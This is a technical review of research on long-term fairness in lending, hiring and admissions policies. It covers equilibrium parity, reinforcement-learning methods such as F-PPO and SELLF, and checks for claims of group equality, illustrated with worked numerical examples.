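The first assumption matters most. The parity rule admits the same fraction of each group, and the most able people reach the threshold most easily, so the people admitted from each group are equally able. F_Q and F_U are therefore the same for both groups. If F_Q were 0.4 and F_U were 0.7 in the disadvantaged group, its share of good outcomes would be 4 to 6 percentage points lower even if it had as many qualified workers as the other group, and the two groups' reputations would not become equal.

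Hu and Chen defend the assumption by noting that researchers have largely discredited genetic explanations of group differences. But ability in the model is whatever people bring to the decision about education, so poor early schooling could make it unequal across groups even if they were equal at birth.

#### Ending the rule

As the reputations converge, the costs of education and the two hiring thresholds converge too. Eventually an employer who uses one threshold for everyone hires the same fraction of each group, so the rule no longer has any effect. Hu and Chen conclude that it need not be permanent.

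However, Theorem 3.1 describes a market with the rule in force. Without the rule, Hu and Chen's proof shows that a single threshold can turn a small difference in outcomes into a larger difference in reputation. If a small gap remains when the rule ends, or a recession opens one later, the groups could diverge again. A government that planned to lift the rule would need to test whether the equal state is stable without it.

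#### Who gains and who loses

Theorem 3.2 compares the equal state with the unequal ones that arise when employers use a single threshold or rely on beliefs about each group. If the demand for skilled workers is unsaturated, some workers are better off in the equal state and none are worse off. Unsaturated demand means that the wage stays at its maximum when more good workers arrive.

A single threshold excludes some able people from the disadvantaged group who would have succeeded in the permanent market. It also admits some less able people from the advantaged group, who then fail there. The parity rule replaces these less able people with the able people who were excluded. Since the less able workers would not have kept a skilled job, Hu and Chen count them as no worse off.

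This counts only permanent jobs. The same workers would have earned the skilled wage in the first market, and under the parity rule they lose whatever that wage was worth to them beyond the cost of their education. The claim that none are worse off is therefore too strong when applied to a whole working life.

### How preferential hiring can preserve a stereotype

Coate and Loury's result is less encouraging. When employers can judge qualifications only by a noisy test, a parity rule can give the group it is meant to help less incentive to become qualified.

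In an invented example, qualified people get a clear pass 30 per cent of the time and an unclear result 70 per cent. Unqualified people get an unclear result 40 per cent of the time and a clear fail 60 per cent. An employer gains 1 from giving a good job to a qualified person and loses 2 from giving it to an unqualified one. The cost of qualifying is spread evenly across people, from zero to 75 per cent of the value of a good job. The disadvantaged group makes up a tenth of the workforce.

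Without a parity rule, the employer can hold a different self-confirming belief about each group. It accepts members of the advantaged group whose results are unclear, so qualified members always get a good job and unqualified members get one 40 per cent of the time. Qualifying therefore improves their chance by 60 percentage points, and 80 per cent of them qualify. The employer rejects members of the disadvantaged group whose results are unclear, so qualifying improves their chance by only 30 percentage points, and 40 per cent of them qualify.

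Now suppose the law requires equal hiring rates. The employer gives good jobs to 88 per cent of the advantaged group, and the cheapest way to comply is to give them to 88 per cent of the disadvantaged group too. To do so, the employer must accept every disadvantaged applicant with an unclear test result and many who clearly fail. An unqualified member of the group now gets a good job 80 per cent of the time, so qualifying raises the chance by only 20 percentage points. The qualified share of the group falls from 40 per cent to 27, then to 22, and settles at 20. Both groups then hold good jobs at the same rate, but the stereotype about the disadvantaged group has become more accurate.

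The rule would also be compatible with both groups being 80 per cent qualified. But if the disadvantaged group slipped to 79 per cent, it would drop to 76 in the next round and keep falling.

Hu and Chen's design avoids this trap in two ways. Employers see the investment itself, so nobody gets an entry-level skilled job without making it. Permanent jobs then depend on each worker's own record, so workers still benefit from being qualified after entry. If employers had to rely on a noisy test at entry, the problem that Coate and Loury describe could return. A parity rule limited to the start of a career is therefore safer than one applied at every stage, but only if employers can tell who has prepared for the job.

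### Computing a policy

Rateike and colleagues take the second approach. The policy maker, who has to know or estimate the dynamics, chooses a goal, such as profit, and a set of fairness constraints, and then searches for a policy that satisfies

minimise J(μ, π) subject to C_fair(μ, π) ≥ 0 and C_conv(P_s) ≥ 0 for both groups.

Here π is the policy, μ contains the groups' feature distributions at the equilibrium the policy produces, and J is the quantity to minimise, such as the bank's losses. C_fair contains the fairness constraints, which can include equilibrium parity within a tolerance. C_conv contains the conditions of the convergence theorem, which ensure that each group reaches its equilibrium from any starting distribution. If the search succeeds with zero tolerance for differences in scores, the result is an equalizing policy.

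With four scores and two groups, a policy consists of eight approval probabilities. Rateike and colleagues use a general-purpose solver to find them. It starts from a policy that approves everyone with probability one half and improves it step by step. For each candidate policy, the program builds both groups' transition matrices and calculates their stationary distributions. Every search took less than ten seconds on a laptop.

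#### Making the problem linear

The problem isn't linear in the approval probabilities, although Rateike and colleagues call it linear. Even in the two-state model, the equilibrium is a ratio, u / (1 − r + u), and the policy affects both the numerator and the denominator. A solver of this kind can stop at a policy that is better than nearby policies but not the best overall.

A standard change of variables removes the difficulty. Let z_s(x, d) be the share of group s that, at equilibrium, has score x and receives decision d, where d is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. Let P_s(x → k | d) be the probability of moving from score x to score k after that decision. The feature distribution is stationary if

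Σ_d z_s(k, d) = Σ_x Σ_d z_s(x, d) · P_s(x → k | d) for every score k and both groups.

The left side is the share with score k now, and the right side is the share with score k in the next round. The groups are equal if

Σ_d z_a(x, d) = Σ_d z_b(x, d) for every score x.

The shares must also be non-negative and add up to 1 in each group. All these conditions are linear in z, because the products of μ and π have become single variables. Profit is linear too. If ρ_s(x) is the chance of repayment, n_s is the group's share of the population, and the bank gains 1 − c from a repaid loan and loses c from a default, the average profit per person is

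Σ_s n_s · Σ_x z_s(x, 1) · (ρ_s(x) − c).

A linear programming solver can then find the most profitable equal state, or establish that no equal state exists. The approval probability for each score is the share with that score who get loans, divided by the share with that score:

π(1 | x, s) = z_s(x, 1) / [z_s(x, 0) + z_s(x, 1)].

If nobody has a particular score at equilibrium, this formula does not define a probability for that score, and the policy maker has to choose one. The policy maker must also check afterwards that each group converges from every starting distribution, because the linear conditions guarantee only that the equal state would persist once reached.

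Demographic parity at equilibrium is also linear in z. Equal opportunity usually isn't, because it compares two ratios whose denominators depend on the policy. Each denominator is the share of a group that is qualified. Equal opportunity becomes linear if the groups have equal feature distributions and people with the same score are equally likely to repay across groups, because the denominators are then equal.

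### What the simulations tested

Rateike and colleagues tested their method on credit-score data for Black and white Americans, sorted into four bins by score. The data show repayment rates at only one point in time, so the researchers had to invent the rules for how scores change over time. In the main simulation, Black borrowers who repaid had a 60 per cent chance of moving up a bin, compared with 40 per cent for white borrowers who repaid. According to the paper's text, a default leaves the score unchanged, but in its printed transition tables 90 per cent of defaulters go to the lowest bin.

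One simulated bank maximised its long-run profit while keeping the equal opportunity gap at equilibrium within 0.01. It gained 0.2 from a repaid loan and lost 0.8 from a default, the same ratio as in the earlier examples. Rateike and colleagues ran its policy for 200 steps from ten random starting distributions, and every run reached the same equilibrium. The convergence theorem guarantees that each policy leads to a single equilibrium from any starting distribution, because in their transition tables people can move from any score to any other in one step. The ten runs therefore confirm that the program works, but they don't show that real borrowers would behave this way.

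The comparison with banks that retrained their models in every round is more informative. A bank that retrained for equal opportunity achieved it by lending to everyone, and lost money. The fixed policy was nearly as fair and earned slightly less than a bank that retrained for profit alone.

A second simulated lender maximised the share of people who would repay, without losing money in the long run. Its accumulated equal opportunity gap was smaller than the profit-maximising bank's for about 40 steps, but then became much larger. By then, about 80 per cent of each group would have repaid a loan, but only about 40 per cent were getting one.

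In another version, refused applicants worked to improve their scores, and the lender refused every white applicant, however high their score. This is probably because, in the transition tables, refusal gave most white applicants a 43 per cent chance of moving up a bin, compared with 23 per cent for Black applicants. If a lender's only goal is to improve people's features, refusing creditworthy people may be the best way to do it.

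None of these policies was designed to equalise scores. Rateike and colleagues state the constraint for equilibrium parity but impose equal opportunity or maximise qualification instead, so their results do not show how much would have to be given up to achieve parity.

### One-off subsidies and lasting changes

The 2024 conference version of the paper adds a distinction between two kinds of intervention. A one-off subsidy changes people's scores but not the probabilities of moving between scores, so it cannot affect the equilibrium if the convergence theorem applies. Changing the equilibrium requires changing those probabilities. For example, the bank could change its policy, or a government could regulate the cost of credit so that more borrowers can repay.

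Rateike and colleagues simulated both kinds. They altered the scores of several populations at the third step, as a subsidy or an economic shock might. One population came within the tolerance for equal opportunity by step 7 and stayed there. Another moved further from fairness and took longer to converge. All the populations ended at the equilibrium they would have reached without the change. In a separate run, the researchers introduced a programme at the third step that advised refused applicants on how to improve their chances. This changed the dynamics, and the share of likely repayers who got loans at equilibrium rose from about 81 to about 94 per cent.

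This seems to contradict Hu and Chen, whose temporary rule has a permanent effect. The results differ because the models have different numbers of equilibria. Rateike and colleagues assume fixed transition probabilities that lead to a single equilibrium, so the effects of any temporary measure fade. In Hu and Chen's labour market, the chance of qualifying depends on the group's reputation, and without the parity rule the market can settle in either an equal or an unequal state, so a temporary rule can move it from one to the other.

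The same can happen with the earlier bank, which lent freely only to groups in which at least half the members were qualified. If a one-time training course raised the qualified share of the 45 per cent group to 50 per cent, that share would eventually settle at 66.7 per cent instead of 20 per cent.

Before relying on a temporary measure, a policy maker should run the model without it, starting from both unequal and equal feature distributions. If every run ends in the same unequal state, only a lasting change can bring equality.

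### When the groups respond differently

Suppose that qualified people in both groups stay qualified with probability r = 0.9, but unqualified people in the advantaged group benefit more from loans. If the bank approves a fraction a of a group, the chance that an unqualified member becomes qualified is

u = 0.05 + 0.2 · a in the advantaged group, and
u = 0.02 + 0.1 · a in the disadvantaged group.

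The equilibrium share of qualified people in a group is u / (0.1 + u). In the long run, 33.3 per cent of the advantaged group are qualified if the bank refuses everyone in it, and 71.4 per cent if it approves everyone. The corresponding limits for the disadvantaged group are 16.7 and 54.5 per cent. The bank can therefore equalise the groups at any share between 33.3 and 54.5 per cent.

Equal shares require equal values of u, because r is the same for both groups. Setting the two expressions equal gives

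a_disadvantaged = 0.3 + 2 · a_advantaged.

| Qualified in both groups | Approved in the advantaged group | Approved in the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 0% | 30% |
| 40% | 8% | 47% |
| 50% | 25% | 80% |
| 54.5% | 35% | 100% |

In the best equal state, 54.5 per cent of each group is qualified. To maintain it, the bank has to approve everyone in the disadvantaged group and 35 per cent of the advantaged group. Both groups then have u = 0.12, so each round reduces the gap between them by 22 per cent. If they start at 70 and 30 per cent qualified, they come within one percentage point of each other after 15 rounds.

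The two approval rates never converge because the groups always respond differently to loans. If the bank later approved 35 per cent of both groups, the disadvantaged group would fall to 35.5 per cent qualified while the advantaged group stayed at 54.5 per cent. Unlike Hu and Chen's rule, this policy has to continue as long as the dynamics last.

It also leaves the advantaged group worse off than if the bank approved everyone. Under that policy, 71.4 per cent of the advantaged group and 54.5 per cent of the disadvantaged group would be qualified. Moving from there to the equal state lowers the advantaged group's rate by 17 points without raising the disadvantaged group's.

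The bank may not be able to afford any of the equal states. Suppose qualified people are those who would repay, and the bank again gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default. If it cannot tell who is qualified, it needs 80 per cent of borrowers to be qualified to break even, and every row in the table is far below that. In the best equal state, it would lose about 1.27 per member of the disadvantaged group in every round. A bank that could identify qualified applicants would lose less, but would still have to lend to many unqualified people to keep the groups equal.

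### When no equal state is within reach

If unqualified people in the advantaged group have more help from elsewhere, so that u = 0.15 + 0.2 · a, that group's equilibrium share can be anywhere from 60 to 77.8 per cent. The disadvantaged group's share still cannot exceed 54.5 per cent, so no approval rates can make the two shares equal.

With more than two scores, comparing such ranges is not enough. With four scores, the bank must choose eight approval probabilities that satisfy three equations (the fourth follows because the shares add up to 1). Although there are more probabilities than equations, there may be no solution because each probability must lie between 0 and 1. The linear program determines whether a solution exists, while a general-purpose solver may miss one that does.

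Rateike and colleagues argue that if their problem has no solution, no other method will find one under the same assumptions, since any method would eventually have to keep the equal state unchanged. This is right for an equal state that stays constant, but it doesn't rule out a policy that varies over time and keeps the groups equal while both rise and fall. Their problem also requires convergence from every starting state, so it can lack a solution even if some policy would lead to equality from the groups' current state.

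If no equal state is reachable, the estimates are the first thing to recheck. In the example, the ranges are 5.5 points apart, and a small error in r or u could explain the gap.

If the estimates are accurate, the most direct remedy is to change the dynamics. The disadvantaged group would reach 60 per cent qualified if its qualified members stayed qualified with probability 0.92 instead of 0.9, or if its unqualified members became qualified with probability 0.15 instead of 0.12 under full approval. Advice for borrowers in difficulty might achieve the first, and better loan terms might achieve the second. The bank would still have to refuse everyone in the advantaged group to keep that group at 60 per cent, so a larger improvement would be better.

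A policy maker could instead accept a tolerance of 5.5 points. This, too, would mean refusing everyone in the advantaged group and approving everyone in the disadvantaged group. Minimising only the gap therefore leads to an extreme policy, so it would be sensible to also limit how far either group may fall. Rateike and colleagues suggest redefining the fair state, and mention minimising the default risk of whichever group has the higher risk as an alternative.

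### Policies that ignore group membership

The policy in the table approves people at different rates solely because of their group. If the bank had to use one approval rate for everyone, equality would require 0.05 + 0.2 · a = 0.02 + 0.1 · a, whose only solution, a = −0.3, is impossible. The gap would stay between about 17 and 19 points whatever rate the bank chose.

In their paper on deep generative models, Hu and colleagues use a causal diagram to explain the conflict. Group membership influences later features both through the institution's decisions and along paths that bypass them. For example, race might affect a person's present income, which might in turn affect their income next year whatever the bank does. A new policy changes only the effects that pass through decisions. If the other paths favour the advantaged group, the decisions have to favour the disadvantaged group enough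 to offset them. A policy that cannot use group membership is less able to do this, and the researchers acknowledge that it may then be impossible to achieve equality.

Hu and colleagues measure the direct use of group membership as the change in the disadvantaged group's average chance of approval if its members were labelled as belonging to the advantaged group and their other features stayed the same. Their method minimises a weighted sum of this quantity, the distance between the groups' feature distributions and the model's prediction errors. The weights set the trade-off between these goals, so a policy trained in this way may achieve neither equality nor full neutrality between groups. They leave open the question of when both are possible.

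The conflict does not arise in every system. If both groups have the same dynamics and repay at the same rate at each score, a fixed policy that ignores group membership gives them identical transition matrices. They then end up equal as long as the convergence theorem applies, and favouring one group could only change how soon that happens. Ignoring group membership is an obstacle to equality when the groups respond differently or face different conditions outside the bank, unless those differences cancel out.

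*Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (Hu and Zhang, 2022) had already noted the same tension, using a different definition of long-term fairness. It required equal decisions between groups at a late round, after excluding the effects of features that the institution can justifiably use and that its decisions do not change. In a simulated bank with five rounds, the method reduced both this gap between groups and the direct effect of group membership to 0.002 in the last round, but its accuracy in that round was 69 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for a model with no fairness constraints. A four-round simulation based on Taiwanese credit-card data gave a similar result, with 69 per cent accuracy against 82.

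These results do not show that a policy can make features equal while ignoring group membership, because approval rates can be equal even when the features behind them differ. In the five-round simulation, one group's financial status rose by 1.0 each round and the other's by only 0.2, regardless of the bank's decisions. The decisions would have had to offset that difference to make the features equal.

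The law may rule out policies that use race. Hu and Zhang cite the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which forbids American lenders to let race influence their decisions, and Hu and colleagues cite the Supreme Court's ruling against the use of race in university admissions. A lender might try to evade such rules by favouring applicants from certain postcodes. Hu and colleagues' measure would not detect this, because it changes only the group label. Hu and Zhang's measure would detect it if the user listed postcode among the features that a lender may not justifiably use.

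Where the law requires a single approval rate, equality has to come from changes outside the decision. Hu and colleagues mention expanded outreach as one possibility but do not study it. In the example with a single rate of 35 per cent, outside support would have to raise the disadvantaged group's chance of becoming qualified from 5.5 to 12 per cent per round.

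## Learning a policy and testing it when the dynamics are unknown

A linear program needs each group's transition probabilities, which a bank may not have. Reinforcement learning does not need them. The learning algorithm observes the current state, such as an applicant's score and group, takes an action, such as approving a loan, and receives a reward, such as the profit. Over many trials, it changes its policy so that actions leading to higher total rewards become more likely. The trials can take place in a simulation or on real people. Rateike and colleagues note that work of this kind typically assumes unknown dynamics and learns through repeated online training. In the experiments described here, however, the researchers wrote the dynamics themselves, so the dynamics are unknown only to the algorithm.

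### Training on the gap between groups

Hu and colleagues start from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update. PPO estimates the advantage of each decision, meaning how much more reward it brings than the policy's average in the same state. Decisions with a positive advantage become more likely. Their own version, F-PPO, adds two fairness corrections. In the lending study, each training iteration works as follows:

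1. Run the current policy on a stream of simulated applicants.
2. After each decision, check whether the opposite decision would give a smaller equal opportunity gap among the latest 300 applicants. If so, and if the policy was not too confident, reverse the decision.
3. Measure the 1-Wasserstein distance between the two groups' scores over the same window, and see how it changes at the next step.
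4. Raise or lower the decision's advantage according to that change.
5. Update the policy, using the decisions as corrected.

Let L_t be the Wasserstein distance at step t, and let S_t be the equal opportunity gap. The adjusted advantage is A + λ · R, where

R = min(0, L_t − L_{t+1}) if S_t > δ, and
R = max(0, L_t − L_{t+1}) if S_t ≤ δ.

In the lending study, λ is 1 and δ is 0.05. A decision's advantage falls if the distance grows while the equal opportunity gap is above 0.05, and rises if the distance shrinks while the gap is at or below that. Otherwise the advantage doesn't change. The bank is therefore not penalized for a growing distance as long as it meets this single-round limit on the gap.

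The correction also accounts for only one step ahead. It changes the advantage of a single decision but not the rewards that PPO adds up over later steps, so an early decision gets no credit for making the gap easier to close later. The signal is also noisy because at each step one applicant enters the window and another leaves. In a group of 150, replacing someone who scores 3 with someone who scores 8 can change the measured distance by 0.03 points, whatever the bank decided. Training has to average out this noise over many decisions.

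In the second step, F-PPO can reverse a decision only if |2p − 1| < τ, where p is the policy's probability of approving the applicant and τ is a threshold. Hu and colleagues explain that this limits reversals to decisions with a confidence close to 50 per cent, but under their published settings that is true only early in training. The threshold is zero until iteration 17 and then rises. By iteration 100, it allows reversals for any p between about 14 and 86 per cent, and by iteration 350 for any p between 0.3 and 99.7 per cent.

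#### The lending study

Applicants arrive one at a time, from either group with equal probability. Scores respond to loans as in the usual lending example, except that each repayment moves a small share of the borrower's group up one score, and each default moves a small share down one. Hu and colleagues compared F-PPO with ordinary PPO, which maximised only profit, and with a bank that maximised profit subject to equal opportunity at every step. They also compared it with A-PPO, which adds a single-round fairness measure to the learning signal and optimises that measure over time.

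Averaged over ten evaluation runs, the four earned similar profits. All except ordinary PPO kept the equal opportunity gap below 0.1. F-PPO had the smallest distance between the groups' scores. Under A-PPO, the distance grew over time and was the largest, even larger than under the bank that ignored fairness.

F-PPO was the only one of the four trained on the distance, so its lead is unsurprising. The A-PPO result is more informative, because it shows that a program can optimise a single-round test over a long period and still move the groups further apart. Both policies were tested in a simulation with the same dynamics as the one used for training, so the results don't show how either would perform if the dynamics had been misjudged.

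Hu and colleagues ran two further simulations. In one, a program assigns units of attention to places where incidents become more frequent if left unattended. In the other, it vaccinates people one by one in a social network with two communities. F-PPO achieved the smallest long-term gaps in both, while A-PPO had the most equal treatment in the short term. Vaccinated and recovered people stay immune, so any policy that kept vaccinating susceptible people would eventually make the communities equal. The vaccination simulation therefore compares how the policies reach equality rather than the equilibria they reach.

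### Learning a simulator from records

An institution can avoid experimenting on people by learning a simulator from its records. In their paper on deep generative models, Hu and colleagues do this in three phases. They fit a model of the institution's past decisions, then train a neural network to generate histories that resemble the recorded ones. Finally, they replace the old decision rule with a new policy and train that policy on the generated histories. The network can continue a history beyond the last recorded round, so they can estimate the gap at a distant round T.

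The method requires that the process generating the data stay the same and that no unrecorded factor influence several of the variables at once. The records also need to cover the decisions that the new policy would make. If a bank has never lent to low scorers, it has no data on how a loan would affect them, and the network has to extrapolate. Hu and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic and semi-synthetic data.

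A learned simulator can also predict equality only because of its design. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, fitted models of how students change over time to three real data sets. They then removed the part of each model that separates the groups, which is a common fairness remedy. The reduced models predicted almost no gap where the data showed one. If a school tested a teaching policy in such a simulator, the groups would appear to reach parity almost regardless of the policy.

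### What a guarantee assumes

Yin, Raab and colleagues, in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, consider an institution that can learn only by using its policy on the real population. Their algorithm, L-UCBFair, works in episodes of H rounds. It observes the distribution of features and qualifications in both groups and chooses a cut-off for each group. It favours cut-offs whose effects are still uncertain, and gives fairness more weight whenever it estimates that the policy has missed the fairness requirement.

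Yin and colleagues prove limits on two totals: the reward lost compared with the best policy that meets the requirement, and the shortfall from the requirement itself. With high probability, after K episodes, neither exceeds roughly

H² · √(d³ · K),

where d is the number of quantities that the algorithm uses to describe the population and the cut-offs. The average per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

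The limit is slow to become informative. Neither total can exceed H per episode in any case, so, ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit improves on that maximum only when K is larger than H² · d³. With H = 100, as in one of the paper's simulations, and d = 5, K must exceed 1.25 million episodes of 100 rounds each.

The proof also makes several assumptions:

- The transition probabilities and rewards are linear functions of the d quantities, which change smoothly with the cut-offs.
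- The institution observes the whole population's distribution without error.
- The dynamics do not change over time.
- Some policy meets the fairness requirement with room to spare.

The last assumption rules out requiring exact equality, because a gap cannot be smaller than zero. The requirement applies to total unfairness over an episode, so meeting it does not show that the groups are equal at equilibrium. Each episode's comparison with the best policy starts from the population's state at the beginning of that episode. If early experiments push a group into a low equilibrium that is hard to leave, the later totals do not include that damage.

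In simulations by Yin and colleagues, people copy whichever behaviour has served others well, and higher acceptance rates lead to lower qualification. When the fairness goal was an equal share of qualified people in each group, both L-UCBFair and R-TD3 steered the groups towards it, and R-TD3 had a lower average loss. R-TD3 adapts a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and has no guarantee. It gradually shifts weight from the institution's losses to fairness, until only fairness counts in the last round.

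How an institution handles uncertainty may also affect fairness, as Segal, George and Dimitrakakis (2023) suggest in *Policy Fairness and Unknown Bias*. For example, a program that explores where it is least certain may experiment most on the smaller group, because it has the fewest records for that group.

### When only accepted people's outcomes are known

A bank has to lend to someone to find out whether they would repay, so it sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it approves. Researchers call these outcomes selective labels. The bank still has the scores of the applicants it refused, so it can compare feature distributions as before. But it cannot directly compare qualification, or see how low scorers would have done with a loan.

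Checking only the accepted applicants doesn't show whether a policy is fair. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* points out that the equal opportunity gap among accepted people is always zero, since all of them were accepted. A bank could also equalise repayment among its borrowers by picking similar people from each group, even if the groups as a whole still differed widely.

The alternative is to predict the missing outcomes, but the errors then distort the gap. Let r_s be the share of group s that the bank refuses, and let ε_s be the average amount by which the predictor overestimates repayment among those people. Then

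measured gap = true gap + (r_a · ε_a − r_b · ε_b).

In an invented example, 70 per cent of group a and 50 per cent of group b would repay a loan. The bank refuses 40 per cent of group a and overestimates the repayment rate of those it refuses by 5 points. It refuses 70 per cent of group b and overestimates their rate by 20 points. Group a then appears to be 72 per cent qualified and group b 64 per cent, so the measured gap is 8 points when the true gap is 20. A program trained to reduce the measured gap could succeed by refusing more people whose repayment it overestimates.

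The paper's algorithm, SELLF, is a version of PPO with two safeguards. When it trains the predictor, it gives extra weight to accepted people who were unlikely to be accepted. It also penalises policies that accept and refuse very different kinds of people, which encourages the bank to take some risks. The theory requires that the dynamics stay constant and that everyone who might be refused had some chance of acceptance under earlier policies.

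The researchers tested SELLF in three simulations, each combining a real starting dataset with invented dynamics. The datasets are American credit scores, the COMPAS data on reoffending, and results from ENEM, a Brazilian school examination. The table gives the gap between the groups in the share of people who are qualified, averaged over time and over ten runs. The target was 0.05.

| Simulation | PPO, reward only | SELLF | Fairness method given the true outcomes |
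|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Reoffending | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| School admission | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

No method reached the target, even with access to the true outcomes, largely because of the dynamics. In the lending simulation, people with the lowest scores are more likely to default than repay, so a loan tends to lower their scores and a refusal leaves them unchanged. In the reoffending simulation, features change only when someone on bail reoffends, and always for the worse, so the gap could close only if the better-off group's features worsened.

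In the school simulation, a student who has passed the examination or joined a preparatory programme has a much better chance of passing from then on. Under the published rules, nearly everyone would eventually gain this advantage whatever the policy, and the remaining gap would depend on social and economic characteristics that never change. The policy can speed up progress but has little influence on the equilibrium.

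The researchers also trained each algorithm only once. Their ten runs show how much chance affects one trained policy, but retraining might have produced a different policy, so the difference between 0.12 and 0.15 is hard to interpret. Selection rates were much easier to equalise than qualification. When the researchers trained SELLF for equal opportunity in the same simulated bank, the gap was 0.03, against 0.38 for PPO.

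### A small gap can be a passing crossing

Two groups moving toward different equilibria may look equal for a moment as their paths cross. Suppose that, in the two-state model, the advantaged group has r = 0.95 and u = 0.05 and starts at 80 per cent qualified, while the disadvantaged group has r = 0.94 and u = 0.14 and starts at 30 per cent.

| Round | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Gap in points |
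|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 50.0 |
| 4 | 69.7% | 53.6% | 16.1 |
| 8 | 62.9% | 63.3% | −0.4 |
| 12 | 58.5% | 67.3% | −8.8 |
| 40 | 50.4% | 70.0% | −19.6 |

A study that stopped at round 8 would report near-perfect equality, although the groups end up 20 points apart with the initially disadvantaged group ahead. Averaging over many runs would not help, because the groups would cross at about the same time in each. Tracking each group separately would show that they were still changing, since in round 8 alone the advantaged group fell by 1.4 points and the disadvantaged group rose by 1.7.

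Training can make such crossings more likely. Hu and colleagues' generative method minimises the gap at a fixed round T, and R-TD3 puts all its weight on fairness in the last round, so neither trains the policy to keep the groups equal afterwards.

### Judging a claim of equilibrium parity

Someone assessing such a claim can proceed as follows.

1. Fix the policy, or include any planned retraining in the test.

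2. Run the system for at least twice as long as the original study did, and plot each group's distribution as well as the gap.

3. Check that one more round changes neither distribution, and allow for slow systems. In the two-state model, the distance still to go is the size of the next change divided by 1 − (r − u). If r − u is 0.99 and a group is moving by only 0.1 points per round, it is still 10 points from equilibrium.

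4. Start again from different distributions, as in the earlier checklist, and add a run in which the groups start equal. If they drift apart, the claim fails.

5. Vary the assumed dynamics. Change each group's transition probabilities separately, within their margins of error, and report the largest gap that results. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*, recommend a similar worst-case calculation over a set of imperfect models, to bound a classifier's errors once people have responded to it.

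6. Report sampling error. A simulation can usually supply the exact distributions, so there is no need to estimate them from a window of applicants. With real samples, two identical groups spread evenly over ten scores will appear about 0.35 points apart on average if each sample has 150 people. Shuffling the group labels many times shows how large a distance chance alone would produce. A result below that level does not prove equality, since a small enough sample would hide almost any gap. The upper end of the confidence interval should be within the tolerance.

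7. Train the policy several times and report the gap for each run. If one group leads by 10 points in half the runs and trails by 10 in the other half, the average difference is zero even though no run reached parity.

8. Test predictions on people whose data played no part in fitting the model. Hounzinhin and colleagues provide a useful pattern, though their audit concerns the cost of removing a gap from predictions and not equilibrium. They fit a correction on some classes, announce its expected cost using others, and measure the result on a third set. On data from Eedi, an online learning platform, the measured cost was within the announced range in all five trials, and the reduction in the gap carried over to new classes in four. For new schools in another data set, ASSISTments, the audit declined to give a verdict, because the model carried no information about the groups there.

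### How little data on real people exists

Most of these steps need records that follow the same people through several rounds of decisions, and researchers have very few. Both Chen and colleagues and the selective-labels researchers took credit scores from a 2007 US Federal Reserve report, then invented the rules for how the scores change. Hounzinhin and colleagues had real records of students over time but did not test a tutoring policy on real students.

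Old records alone are not enough to learn the dynamics, because they do not contain people's responses to a policy that nobody has used. Chen and colleagues note that a developer cannot observe the new distribution until after deployment, and they leave collecting data from real people to future work. Yin and colleagues concede that only deployment on actual populations could truly validate their approach, and that this may be "practically and ethically fraught".

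A lender could learn something about the dynamics from a limited trial in which it approved a random share of applicants just below its cut-off and followed both the approved and the refused applicants, but it would need to follow many people. Suppose r is 0.9 in both groups, while u is 0.10 in one and 0.12 in the other. The groups would settle at 50 and 54.5 per cent qualified. The lender would need to follow about 3,800 unqualified people in each group for a full round to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference in u at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

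## Weighing the time before equilibrium

A policy can pass all these checks and still leave the disadvantaged group behind for generations, because equilibrium parity does not limit how long the groups take to become equal or how far apart they are in the meantime.

In the earlier two-state example, 60 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other started out qualified. With r = 0.9 and u = 0.2, this gap of 0.3 fell below 0.01 in ten rounds. If r were 0.99 and u were 0.01 in both groups, each round would multiply the gap by 0.98, and the same progress would take 169 rounds. If a round is a year, that is longer than anyone who started in the disadvantaged group will live.

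Both systems fully meet the criterion, but the gap summed over all rounds, 0.3 / (1 − r + u), is 1 in the fast system and 15 in the slow one. If people stay in the system throughout, this sum is the number of extra rounds that an average member of the advantaged group spends qualified.

A slow system also makes the prediction less reliable, because r and u have to stay the same for 169 rounds.

### The case for judging the next round

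One response is to drop the limit and ask what a policy does to people in the next round. Liu and colleagues measure this by the change in a group's mean score,

change in mean = Σ_x μ(x | s) · π(1 | x, s) · Δ(x),

where Δ(x) is the expected change in score of a borrower who starts at x. A positive change is improvement, zero is stagnation and a negative change is "active harm". A policy does "relative harm" if it leaves the group with a lower mean than a bank that pursued only profit would.

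An outcome curve plots this change against the share of the group that gets a loan. The invented group below is divided into quarters, and the bank lends first to the members most likely to repay. As in Liu and colleagues' simulation, a repaid loan adds 75 points and a default subtracts 150.

| Quarter | Chance of repaying | Expected change per borrower | Share with loans so far | Change in group's mean |
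|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 90% | +52.5 | 25% | +13.1 |
| Second | 70% | +7.5 | 50% | +15.0 |
| Third | 50% | −37.5 | 75% | +5.6 |
| Bottom | 30% | −82.5 | 100% | −15.0 |

A bank that gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default lends only to the top quarter of the group, which raises the group's mean score by 13.1 points. Lending to half the group would raise the mean most. Lending to more than 55 per cent does relative harm, and lending to more than about 82 per cent does active harm.

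Demographic parity can push a bank that far if the disadvantaged group is small, because the larger group then mostly determines the common lending rate. If the disadvantaged group makes up 18 per cent of applicants, the bank will lend even to that group's bottom quarter as long as the last borrower it accepts from the other group has a better than 91 per cent chance of repaying.

Liu and colleagues found active harm of this kind in a simulation based on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the mean score of Black borrowers. Equal opportunity had about the same effect on them as maximizing profit alone. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank lent so cautiously that neither rule did active harm. The scores and repayment rates came from data, but the researchers chose how much a repayment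 or default changed a borrower's score.

They deliberately stop at one round, because the designer of a system usually knows when someone will next evaluate and perhaps redesign it, and because over longer periods economic conditions may matter more than the bank's decisions. These are serious reasons not to rely on an equilibrium 169 rounds away.

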